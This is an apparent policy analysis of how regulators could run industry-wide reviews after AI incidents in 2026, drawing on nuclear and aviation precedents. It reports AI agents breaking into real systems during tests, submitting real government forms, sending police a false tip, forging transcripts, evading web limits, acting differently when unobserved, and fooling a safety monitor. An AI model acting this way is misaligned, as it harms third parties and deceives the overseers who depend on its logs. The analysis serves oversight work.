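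GovAI makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which together would cover all the July break-ins. Another two concern evidence. Developers should preserve specified data, and it should be easier to tell which agent did what. The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and for trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Its last recommendation is that developers should have to plan repairs, somebody should check that they make them, and the whole industry should learn the lessons.

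This last recommendation is the closest to an industry-wide review, but it resembles an NRC information notice more than a bulletin. Other developers would learn what went wrong at A, but unless they also had to reply, the regulator would still not know whether they had the same fault. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a federal workshop in May 2026, makes a similar distinction between sharing knowledge and reporting an incident. Developers, researchers and governments continually share knowledge with one another, while reporting an incident means formally notifying a government body. A regulator's question to a company that has had no incident fits neither category.

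### The October mandate

In October 2026, the White House responded to incidents at one AI developer by making a demand of all of them. On October 4, President Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described its job as reconciling fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. The task force took its first action five days after it was announced.

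On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had wanted the model to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that. The applications were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

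Another model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was visiting randomly selected websites in a test and presented itself as somebody who might know about the case. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, but according to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it only in late September and notified them in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A duty to search old test records might have shortened that delay, but a deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would have done little to reduce it.

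Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior. In different cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these incidents significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September, and said their real-world impact was minimal.

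The task force reacted much more strongly. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), it told all companies to report incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place to prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. It also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organizations, and to help anyone its models had harmed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

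The demand's legal authority is unclear. The statement cited no statute, only the government's responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers. The memorandum was presumably the commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes that agreement as part of a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and internal controls. A moral commitment by six companies cannot create a legal duty for other developers, nor can a task force create one by declaring that something is not optional.

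Companies still had practical reasons to comply. The administration had used export controls against one developer's model in June, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. But these powers are meant for punishing other conduct, and a developer that resisted would probably have had a good case.

Curi and colleagues note that the statement also did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. It set no deadline beyond "immediately" and did not define an incident. Taken literally, it covered all of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic were already examining. The task force had adopted the broadest possible trigger, but only for a reporting requirement.

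On October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

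A day later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition that the task force could have used. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Notifying the government is one of the document's ten recommended practices, all of them voluntary.

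This definition is much better than California's for finding faults that other developers might share, because it depends on what the model did rather than how much damage followed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and the Hugging Face break-in clearly was one. Some of Irregular's cases are less clear, because if a tester names a fictional company as the target and a real company turns out to have that name, a developer could argue that the model was following instructions. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker induced, so a jailbreak that worked on every developer's model would not qualify, even though it would be an obvious reason to write to all of them. The task force's broader list includes jailbreaks.

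The six signatories have since agreed on several deadlines, including the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), they also pledged to have an internal safety team and a plan for technical controls by that date, followed by minimum internal standards and a board review by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for incident reports or for finishing the audits.

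The October statement required every company to report its own incidents but did not require any of them to answer questions about Anthropic's incident. The task force could have asked the other developers whether their models had submitted forms to real government websites during tests since the start of the year, and given them two weeks to search their records. This would have cost far less than $20 million, so it would have been easy to justify even if the chance of finding anything was small.

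## Which developers count as similar enough to be included

A regulator can send questions to developers that only loosely resemble the one that had the incident, but it needs a much closer resemblance to order a developer to stop work. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the NRC sent questions to the operators of almost every power reactor in the country within 17 days, but it shut down only the reactors from one manufacturer.

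### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor opened to release pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping for more than two hours. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators thought the system was filling up and cut back the emergency pumps, which left much of the core uncovered. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

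The NRC began with other reactors made by the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. In *Bulletin 79-05* (April 1, 1979), the agency said it had not determined the specific causes, but thought that parts of the accident could probably happen at those reactors. Four days later, in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), it listed six human, design and mechanical failures and told the same plants to search their records for similar events.

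By April 11, operator error looked like a large part of the problem. Operators at any plant can misread a gauge, so NRC's *Bulletin 79-06* (1979) extended the agency's questions to pressurized-water reactors from other manufacturers. Three days later, NRC's *Bulletin 79-08* (1979) extended them to boiling-water reactors. These have no pressurizer, so the NRC asked about the water gauges on the reactor vessel instead. It also sent copies of the first bulletins to research facilities, without asking for a reply.

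| Type of plant | Number | Questions sent | Time to answer | Shutdown orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox | 9 | April 1 | 10 days | Yes, in May |
| Other pressurized-water | 34 | April 11 | 14 days | No |
| Boiling-water | About 28 | April 14 | 10 days for most questions | No |

The numbers follow from counts that The Harvard Crimson printed that April, and the nine include both reactors at Three Mile Island. The NRC (1979) explained in a letter to Thad Cochran, a member of Congress, that its orders of May 7 to 17 covered the seven other operating units of similar design. Those units had to shut down, or stay shut down, until they could better handle sudden disturbances. The last of them got permission to restart on July 6.

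According to NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses* (1979), an environmental group had sought a much broader response. The day after the accident, it petitioned the agency to suspend the license of every pressurized-water reactor, arguing that the accident had invalidated their safety evaluations. That would have closed 43 plants because they broadly resembled the one where the accident happened. The NRC eventually questioned even more plants than the petition named, but answering questions is far less of a burden than shutting down.

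The NRC could have asked some of these questions 18 months earlier. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock and Wilcox plant, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated. According to the Kemeny Commission, neither told other utilities what operators should do in that situation, although one of the manufacturer's engineers had warned in a memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core.

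The plants to warn after the Davis-Besse event in 1977 would have been easy to identify, since the manufacturer knew where its reactors were. But the NRC did not send operators an account of the event until its first bulletin, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### The MD-11 and the DC-10

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed after its left engine came off during takeoff from Louisville, along with the pylon that attaches the engine to the wing. Four days later, the FAA grounded all 109 MD-11s on the US register until operators had inspected and repaired them by an approved method (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2025). Boeing had itself recommended the grounding (Broderick, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*, 2025).

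On November 14 the FAA added the DC-10 and its modernized version, the MD-10, which brought the total to 167 aircraft. Its only stated reason was that the structure joining engine and pylon was similar in design. The cause of the accident was still under investigation, but the FAA knew which part had come off and could check which other aircraft had a similar one.

The extension also caused little disruption. ch-aviation counted seven DC-10s in active service in the United States and 11 related aircraft in storage, so most of the 58 additional aircraft on the register were probably not flying. The FAA might have hesitated longer over a model that carried thousands of passengers a day.

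The FAA widened its review to aircraft that shared a part, while the NRC widened its review to plants where people could make the same mistake, even if the plants had quite different parts. An AI regulator would need to be able to widen a review on either ground.

### Five ways AI developers can be alike

| What the developers share | Record that would show it | Who holds the record | What it helps to predict |
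|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier or a piece of software | Contracts, customer lists, software inventories | Supplier and developer | Software flaws, open connections, badly built tests |
| Weights, or training on another model's outputs | Version histories, training data records, logs of queries | The developer, and sometimes the maker of the original model | Inherited behavior, attacks that worked on the original |
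| A training method | Scoring code, training tasks, contracts with data vendors | Almost always the developer alone | Cheating, recklessness, refusal to give up |
| A safeguard design | Specifications and test results for filters and monitors | The developer, with outlines in public documents | Jailbreaks, alarms that fail to go off |
| A level of capability | Benchmark scores, computing used in training | Partly public, otherwise developers and outside testers | How much damage a failure could do |

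**A shared supplier or shared software** is the easiest similarity to prove, because there is usually an invoice. For example, according to Devanney, engineers at the Beaver Valley nuclear plant found a bug in software for designing pipe supports that understated earthquake forces, in some cases by a factor of six. On March 13, 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered the five plants that had relied on the software to shut down, regardless of who had built their reactors.

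A regulator can use a customer list to decide which developers to question, but the list doesn't show which of them have the fault. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection in Irregular's tests until extra monitoring revealed it. A regulator would therefore have to require the customers to check for the fault.

The same firm describes a case in which a customer list would have been the wrong place to start. The accounts that OpenAI's agents compromised included one belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing platform. Modal said nobody had breached the platform itself. If that is right, Modal's other customers had no more reason to worry than users of any other service.

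**Common descent.** Two models can start from the same weights, for example when several companies adapt a model that anyone may download. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation. Either way, the newer model may pick up a fault that its developer never introduced and doesn't know about.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is simple to trace within one company. It is harder to trace between companies because AI developers commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, so a developer that admits to distillation may be admitting to a breach of contract. The company whose model supplied the outputs may have logs of suspicious queries, but it probably can't prove how the answers were used. A regulator would get more honest replies if it promised not to pass them on to that company. Researchers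 can also measure how similar two models are, which might suggest a common ancestor missing from the developers' records.

Most frontier developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Their use of the same method is weak evidence that they share a fault, because the fault may be in how one developer assigns scores.

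Suppose developer A gives a model 1 point for completing a task and nothing for failing or giving up. Trying a forbidden shortcut that works with probability p then earns p points on average, so it beats giving up however unlikely the shortcut is to work. Developer B also gives 1 point for completing a task, but it gives 0.2 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. It deducts 1 point whenever its monitoring catches a shortcut, which happens half the time. At B, trying the shortcut earns p − 0.5 points on average, so it beats reporting that the task is impossible only if p is above 0.7.

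Both hypothetical developers use reinforcement learning, but only A has taught its model that stopping is never worthwhile. Because models' inability to quit contributed to the 2026 incidents, a regulator could have asked every developer how many points a model gets for giving up. The answer is in the scoring code, which outsiders rarely see.

**Safeguard design.** Developers publish more about their safeguards than about their training. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks the safety framework it must publish (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A regulator can use these frameworks to find developers that rely on the same general idea, but would need the filters' specifications to know whether two filters would miss the same request.

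The review would also have to cover where each developer switches its safeguards on. Anthropic said that the filters and monitoring on its released models would have blocked what its models did in Irregular's tests, but the tests ran without them. A developer with the same safeguards on its products might have had the same incident or none, depending on how it ran its tests.

Laws already sort developers by capability, using computing power as a proxy because it is easy to count. California's law applies from 10²⁶ training operations, and the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply from 10²⁵. Capability is a fair guide to how much a model could do once it reached the internet, but a poor guide to whether it would do it, since the newer model in Anthropic's replays was more restrained.

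### Training methods, safeguards and architectures

A licensing law might direct the regulator to review developers with similar training methods, safeguards or architectures. These criteria are less precise than they sound, because each can cover almost anything from a single company to the whole industry.

| Criterion | Wording that includes nearly everyone | Wording that separates developers |
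|---|---|---|
| Training method | Uses reinforcement learning | Gives a model no credit for reporting that a task is impossible |
| Safeguard | Filters dangerous requests | Has a filter that cannot read encoded text |
| Architecture | Is a transformer | Runs a particular version of the code that stores users' text during a conversation |

Architecture is the weakest of these criteria because nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design that works out how each piece of a text relates to the others. "Transformer" therefore hardly divides frontier developers, whereas "pressurized-water reactor" at least divided the country's nuclear plants into two large groups in 1979. An architectural criterion narrow enough to be useful usually amounts to a test for shared software, as in the table.

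Comparing developers by their safeguards works better, provided the law counts the isolation of test computers as a safeguard. The open connection in Irregular's tests was a failed safeguard, and the narrow wording, "relies on Irregular to isolate its tests", would have covered the right customers. A law that counted only the safeguards on released products would have missed the break-ins.

A regulator could check the wording of a similarity criterion by asking whether two real developers would answer it differently. If every developer would answer yes, the criterion can justify a letter to the whole industry but not a heavier demand on any particular developer. It would be better for the statute to leave the list of criteria open and require the regulator to describe the suspected fault specifically enough for a developer to say whether it has that fault.

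### An existing legal test

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), already has a test for when one AI model is like another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. A developer need not hire independent evaluators for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions. It must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must know it well. There must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

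The new model then has to pass three comparisons with it:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer must leave a wide margin of safety where the evidence is uncertain. It compares models separately for each kind of risk, so a model can count as similar for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. An industry-wide review should do the same, since a regulator usually learns about one kind of risk from an incident.

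The test requires far more information than one developer has about another. Under the code, a developer counts as knowing its own models well enough, but it needs everything required for a full risk assessment, including the weights, for anyone else's model. Anthropic and OpenAI could not run this comparison on each other's models. Only a regulator that collected both companies' files could do it. The European AI Office comes closer to this than any US agency, because it receives signatories' unredacted safety frameworks and their reports on each model.

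Another limitation is that the test was written to excuse models no more dangerous than the reference, so a more capable model fails it. A regulator that used it to decide whom to review after an incident would leave out the stronger models, which may need review most.

The most useful part for a review is the rule for when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. If a developer has excused a small model from outside evaluation because it resembles a larger one, and an incident then shows that the larger one's cyber risk is unacceptable, the larger model can no longer serve as a reference for that risk. The developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the assessments it skipped for the small model. The logic is the same as the NRC's, since a fault in one model removes an assumption about another. But six months is very slow compared with the ten days that Babcock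 and Wilcox plants had.

The code also contains a looser test. A signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss involving "similar models" that probably means its own models' risks are unacceptable. This goes further towards an industry-wide review than any US law, because a developer may have to act on a competitor's incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, other signatories should at least have considered whether it required them to reassess their frameworks.

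Each developer decides for itself whether its model is similar, using whatever information it has. The definition of similar covers a model's capabilities, tendencies and what it has access to, but leaves out suppliers and training methods. A developer that knows little about its rival's model can honestly conclude that the two models are different. Kodama and Chen also point out that Meta has not signed the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the underlying law.

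### Redrawing the list as the cause becomes clearer

On the day of an incident, the regulator can only guess at the cause, so its first list of similar developers will often be wrong. In 2026, the best guess about the cause changed at least twice.

| Date | Newly suspected cause | Developers most likely to share it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | A flaw in the package server at OpenAI | Users of the same server software |
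| July 30 | An open connection in Irregular's tests | Irregular's customers |
| September | Recklessness and biased reasoning in Anthropic's models | Developers with similar training, whoever runs their tests |

If a regulator had finalized its list on July 21, it might have written to companies with the same package server and never asked about Irregular. If it had waited until July 30, a developer that built all its own tests would not have been asked the questions about behavior that became important in September.

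The break-in required both an open connection and bad behavior by the models, so Irregular's customers still belonged on the list after Anthropic revised its account. Following Three Mile Island, the NRC similarly kept its strictest demands on Babcock and Wilcox plants even after it began questioning everyone else. A regulator should remove a developer from the list only when the evidence has ruled out the suspected cause or the developer has shown that it doesn't have the fault.

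There are so few frontier labs that the regulator can send all of them a few basic questions. It can then use their similarity to the lab that had the incident to decide which ones get harder questions, as the NRC did when it ranked reactors after the cracks at Oconee. A developer can easily be similar enough to justify an inquiry but not a suspension.

Someone must also decide when to revisit the list of included developers. Under the EU code, as Kodama and Chen describe it, a developer with an unresolved serious incident must send an updated report at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyze the root cause, so each would be a good time to add or remove developers. However, four weeks is a long gap at the start, given that the NRC widened its scope from one manufacturer to every type of light-water reactor in two weeks.

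Developers will argue about the cause of the incident because it determines which of them are reviewed. The company that had the incident would probably prefer an industry-wide cause, which would spread the blame and put its competitors under review too. The competitors would prefer a cause that doesn't apply to them. Irregular's explanation, a coincidence of names, would have produced a very short list of developers to review. A regulator should publish the fault it suspects and its reasons for leaving anyone out, so that outsiders can object before there is another incident.

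### Open-weight models and developers abroad

Licensing gives a regulator power over licensees, but a fault can spread to models that have no licensee. A developer that has released a model's weights can say how it trained the model, but it usually can't say who is running copies or how the copies have been modified.

Open weights help a review in one way, because the regulator can download the model and test it for the fault without permission. The test result would be much better evidence than similarities found in documents. The regulator still wouldn't have the training records, so it might confirm the fault without learning its cause. If the model had the fault, the regulator could write to licensees that had built on it or trained on its outputs, and to large companies that host it for others if the law covered them. For everyone else, it could at best publish a warning, much as the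 NRC did for research facilities in 1979.

Whether a review includes foreign developers depends partly on how the law is written. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so American developers have to follow them. A US licensing law could likewise apply to any developer that sells access to American customers, including a Chinese one. But a Chinese company might leave the US market rather than hand over its scoring code.

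A US license review would not reach a company that has no American business and only publishes its weights online. Such a company may still share a supplier, a training method or an ancestor model with US licensees, but the regulator would have to leave its answers blank. The regulator could ask a counterpart abroad to put the same questions to the company, if one has the power to do so. Otherwise, it can ask its own licensees whether they use anything the foreign developer made.

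## How investigators would establish that a vulnerability is shared

To show that developer B has the fault behind an incident at developer A, investigators need evidence from B itself. A shared supplier or a similar training method is a good reason to look, but B may have fixed the problem years ago or never had it. Investigators would start by preserving records, finding the cause at A and defining it as a testable condition. Next they would trace what other companies share with A, search those companies' records and try to reproduce the failure on their models. An independent party would then check the result.

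Outsiders can do very little today to establish that a vulnerability is shared. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz objects that nobody outside the labs could discover, reproduce or verify the 2026 incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems, though it didn't know whose models were responsible until OpenAI told it.

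### Preserving the records

On the first day, the regulator should tell every developer that might be affected to keep its records, because repairs can destroy evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff erased their agents' earlier messages just by rebuilding a server. Developers should keep transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did), network logs, test instructions and the unchanged test environment.

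They should also keep the model in a form that investigators can use. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. These precautions were reasonable, but they ruled out the most direct way to test explanations of the model's behavior.

A transcript can also be false. During the attack, OpenAI's agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set. All of these looked like small trials, but a more skillful forgery would have been harder to spot. By July 19 the agents also had administrator access to the machines that held their message board. They could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, though the investigators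 thought this unlikely. Investigators could check transcripts against network logs if those logs were stored where models can't reach them.

It also matters who selects the records. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript each came from. This showed that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. A regulator could use the same check on any developer that hands over only some of its records.

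### Finding a cause that others can test for

Investigators can read the model's reasoning, ask it questions, or replay the incident with one detail changed and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic trusts the first two methods most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them and replays are sensitive to setup. Replays still seem more useful for a review of several companies, since they don't depend on a model's account of itself, which can change depending on who it expects to read it. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when told its operators wouldn't read the answer.

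The replays also ruled out the explanation that the models simply failed to recognize that their targets might be real. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 described its target as possibly real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without those signs. It gave up its original plan only when a line in the computer's output stated that the site was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence made no difference, but it mostly held back once it encountered a notice forbidding access. A regulator that asked other developers whether their models can recognize a real system would have missed the problem in both models.

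Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding this reasoning. Investigators may therefore learn only what triggers a failure, not how the model came to have it, but knowing the trigger is enough to write a condition for other developers to test.

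For the 2026 break-ins, investigators would need to check for at least two conditions. The first is that a machine in the test environment can connect to a public internet address although the instructions say there is no internet access. An engineer can check that directly. The second is that the model, when it can't reach its assigned target, attacks a system the instructions don't name in more than, say, 1% of 1,000 runs. The second condition needs a threshold because developers could otherwise choose whether to answer yes or no.

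A badly chosen condition can make the whole review misleading. Nearly every developer would pass if the condition were as narrow as a fictional company sharing its name with a real one, and almost none would if it were as broad as a model sometimes exceeding its instructions. Investigators should first test the condition on developer A's records, where it should pick out the runs that went wrong and few others.

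### Extent of condition and extent of cause

Nuclear investigators distinguish the extent of condition, which is where else the same fault exists, from the extent of cause, which is what else the same cause could have damaged. At Davis-Besse, the condition was a corroded reactor lid, so the NRC asked other plants about their lids. The cause, leaking acid that nobody had cleaned up, could also have damaged other parts of the cooling system, so the NRC asked about those too.

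In AI, the open internet connection in Irregular's tests is an example of a condition. Its extent includes any other test environment that has an internet connection despite instructions stating that it has none, whether the developer or another supplier built it.

One likely cause of the break-ins was that a model that couldn't complete its task looked for a substitute. The same behavior could cause harm well outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's visa applications are a plausible example, since the model submitted the real government form after the practice copy failed to load. Investigators looking only for break-ins would have missed this case because it didn't involve one.

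Anthropic's September search came closer to establishing the extent of the cause by including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, but the company's summary said only that it found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A report on the extent of a cause should also include mild cases, because the same cause might do more harm at another company.

### Tracing common sources

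Investigators can use a customer list or a training record to decide where to look, but neither proves that two developers share a vulnerability. Developers with no known link may still share one, because they can produce the same weakness independently.

The victims may have better evidence than the developers. When Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, it found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" is apparently short for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. If so, and if the victim kept good records, it might have found evidence of other developers' models before any of those developers searched its own files.

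### The beta-factor

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor to measure how many of a component's failures come from a cause that also affects similar components:

**β = common-cause failure rate ÷ total failure rate**

Suppose a plant has two identical backup pumps, and each fails in 10 out of every 1,000 emergencies. Nine of each pump's ten failures affect only that pump, for example because of a worn bearing. The other one disables both pumps, for example because workers put the wrong lubricant in each. Beta, the fraction of a pump's failures that disable both, is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1.

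If every failure were independent, both pumps would fail in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, emergencies. The shared cause alone disables both in 1 in 1,000. Adding the chance of two separate failures, 0.009 × 0.009, brings the total to about 1.08 in 1,000, nearly 11 times the rate if failures were independent. The second pump therefore makes a total failure about nine times less likely, rather than a hundred times.

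AI safeguards can fail together in the same way. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

A regulator would like to know beta for frontier developers, the share of their failures that have a cause extending beyond one company. The 2026 incidents don't settle its value, because the estimate depends on which common cause is assumed. Leaving aside the British institute's exercise, developers disclosed about eight break-in incidents during tests. One was OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, and the other seven happened in Irregular's tests: four at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI, Meta and Google. If the common cause is the open connection, it explains seven of the eight, and beta is 0.88. If it is the coincidence of names,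 it explains at most four, and beta is no more than 0.5. Counting Google's three victims separately would change both figures.

Even if everyone agreed on the cause, eight events would be too few to estimate reliably what share of failures have a common cause. If seven of the eight do, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.47 to almost 1. If four do, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.84. These intervals also assume that the events are independent, which common-cause failures are not.

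The count is probably biased too. Irregular alerted its customers, so a failure they shared was more likely to come to light than one at a single developer that never searched its records. Beta is also harder to estimate for AI models than for pumps, because developers replace their models within months, while many plants have run similar pumps for decades. Even a reliable beta would not equal the chance that B has A's fault, since a common cause might affect only two developers out of five.

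### How many clean runs are enough?

A look-back at B can turn up real cases, which are much stronger evidence than any resemblance between the companies. A look-back that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

In its first search, Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, a rate p of about 1 in 23,500. If every run at B had the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that n runs were all clean would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

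**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 70,400**

B would therefore need roughly 70,000 comparable runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The last column of the table assumes that, before the search, there was a 20% chance that B had the fault at Anthropic's rate and an 80% chance that B did not have it at all.

| Runs searched | Chance of finding a case if B has the fault | Chance that B has the fault after a clean search |
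|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 14% |
| 23,500 | 63% | 8% |
| 70,400 | 95% | 1% |

If 10,000 runs turn up no sign of the vulnerability, the chance that it is shared falls only from 20% to 14%. That is still above the 8% threshold for going ahead with the $20 million inquiry in the earlier example.

The 70,000 runs also have to be comparable. An article on btw.media warns against using 141,006 as the denominator of a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. Many of them may have had little chance of going wrong. Each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company. If B's records are mostly ten-minute tests, even 70,000 of them provide almost no evidence about whether B shares the vulnerability.

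The figure is even more optimistic because four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting three separate events instead of six doubles the required number of runs to about 141,000.

Even that may be too few if B keeps repeating the same tests. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 scenarios can lead a model to break out, and that B has run 100 scenarios 700 times each, for a total of 70,000 runs. There is a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 scenarios is dangerous, so B will probably find nothing, however often it repeats them. B would need about 1,000 different scenarios to have a 95% chance of including a dangerous one.

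These calculations assume that the search recognizes every case it examines. A search that recognizes only half needs twice as many runs. Irregular points out that logs of cybersecurity tests are full of attacks the model was supposed to carry out, so ordinary monitoring tools flag far too much. An AI that reads the model's reasoning could also be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was. In its September search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Starting with addresses is sensible because a scan can find them regardless of how the model explains its actions.

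That search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check but an easy one, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A regulator could make the check harder for B by adding disguised copies of known cases to its records and counting how many B finds. The regulator could also tell B to start with the runs most similar to those that went wrong, such as long attacks in which the model lost its target, because a few thousand of those would be more informative than 70,000 assorted tests.

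### Reproducing the failure safely

Investigators can reproduce a failure with far fewer runs, because they put the model directly in the dangerous situation. Anthropic built a simulated internet and gave its models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. At a rate of 30%, the formula for look-backs requires only nine runs. Unlike a look-back, however, the experiment doesn't measure how often the situation arises.

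A safe reproduction has to be simulated, and a capable model may notice. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model might attack a simulated company but leave a real one alone, so the experiment would exaggerate the danger. It might also behave better because it suspects a test.

If B's model fails the same exercise, B has a similar weakness, though perhaps for a different reason. Investigators could then vary the exercise in the same ways they did for A's model. If a notice forbidding access stops both models and evidence that the target is real stops neither, it becomes more likely that both fail for the same reason. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers could already try replaying it with their own models. However, those models would be continuing a run that another company's model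 began, which might make them behave unusually.

B shouldn't see the exercise in advance, because it could train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to protect their private tests just as developers need to protect their systems. Competitors could do some of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to such an arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Each would have the skill to find faults in the other's models but also a commercial interest in the result, so a regulator should preferably run the same exercise on everyone.

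### Who may see the evidence, and who may publish it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them might take trade secrets to competitors.

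*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it seeks only the removal of confidential details, not a veto over entire reports, and that evaluators are free to disclose any major redactions.

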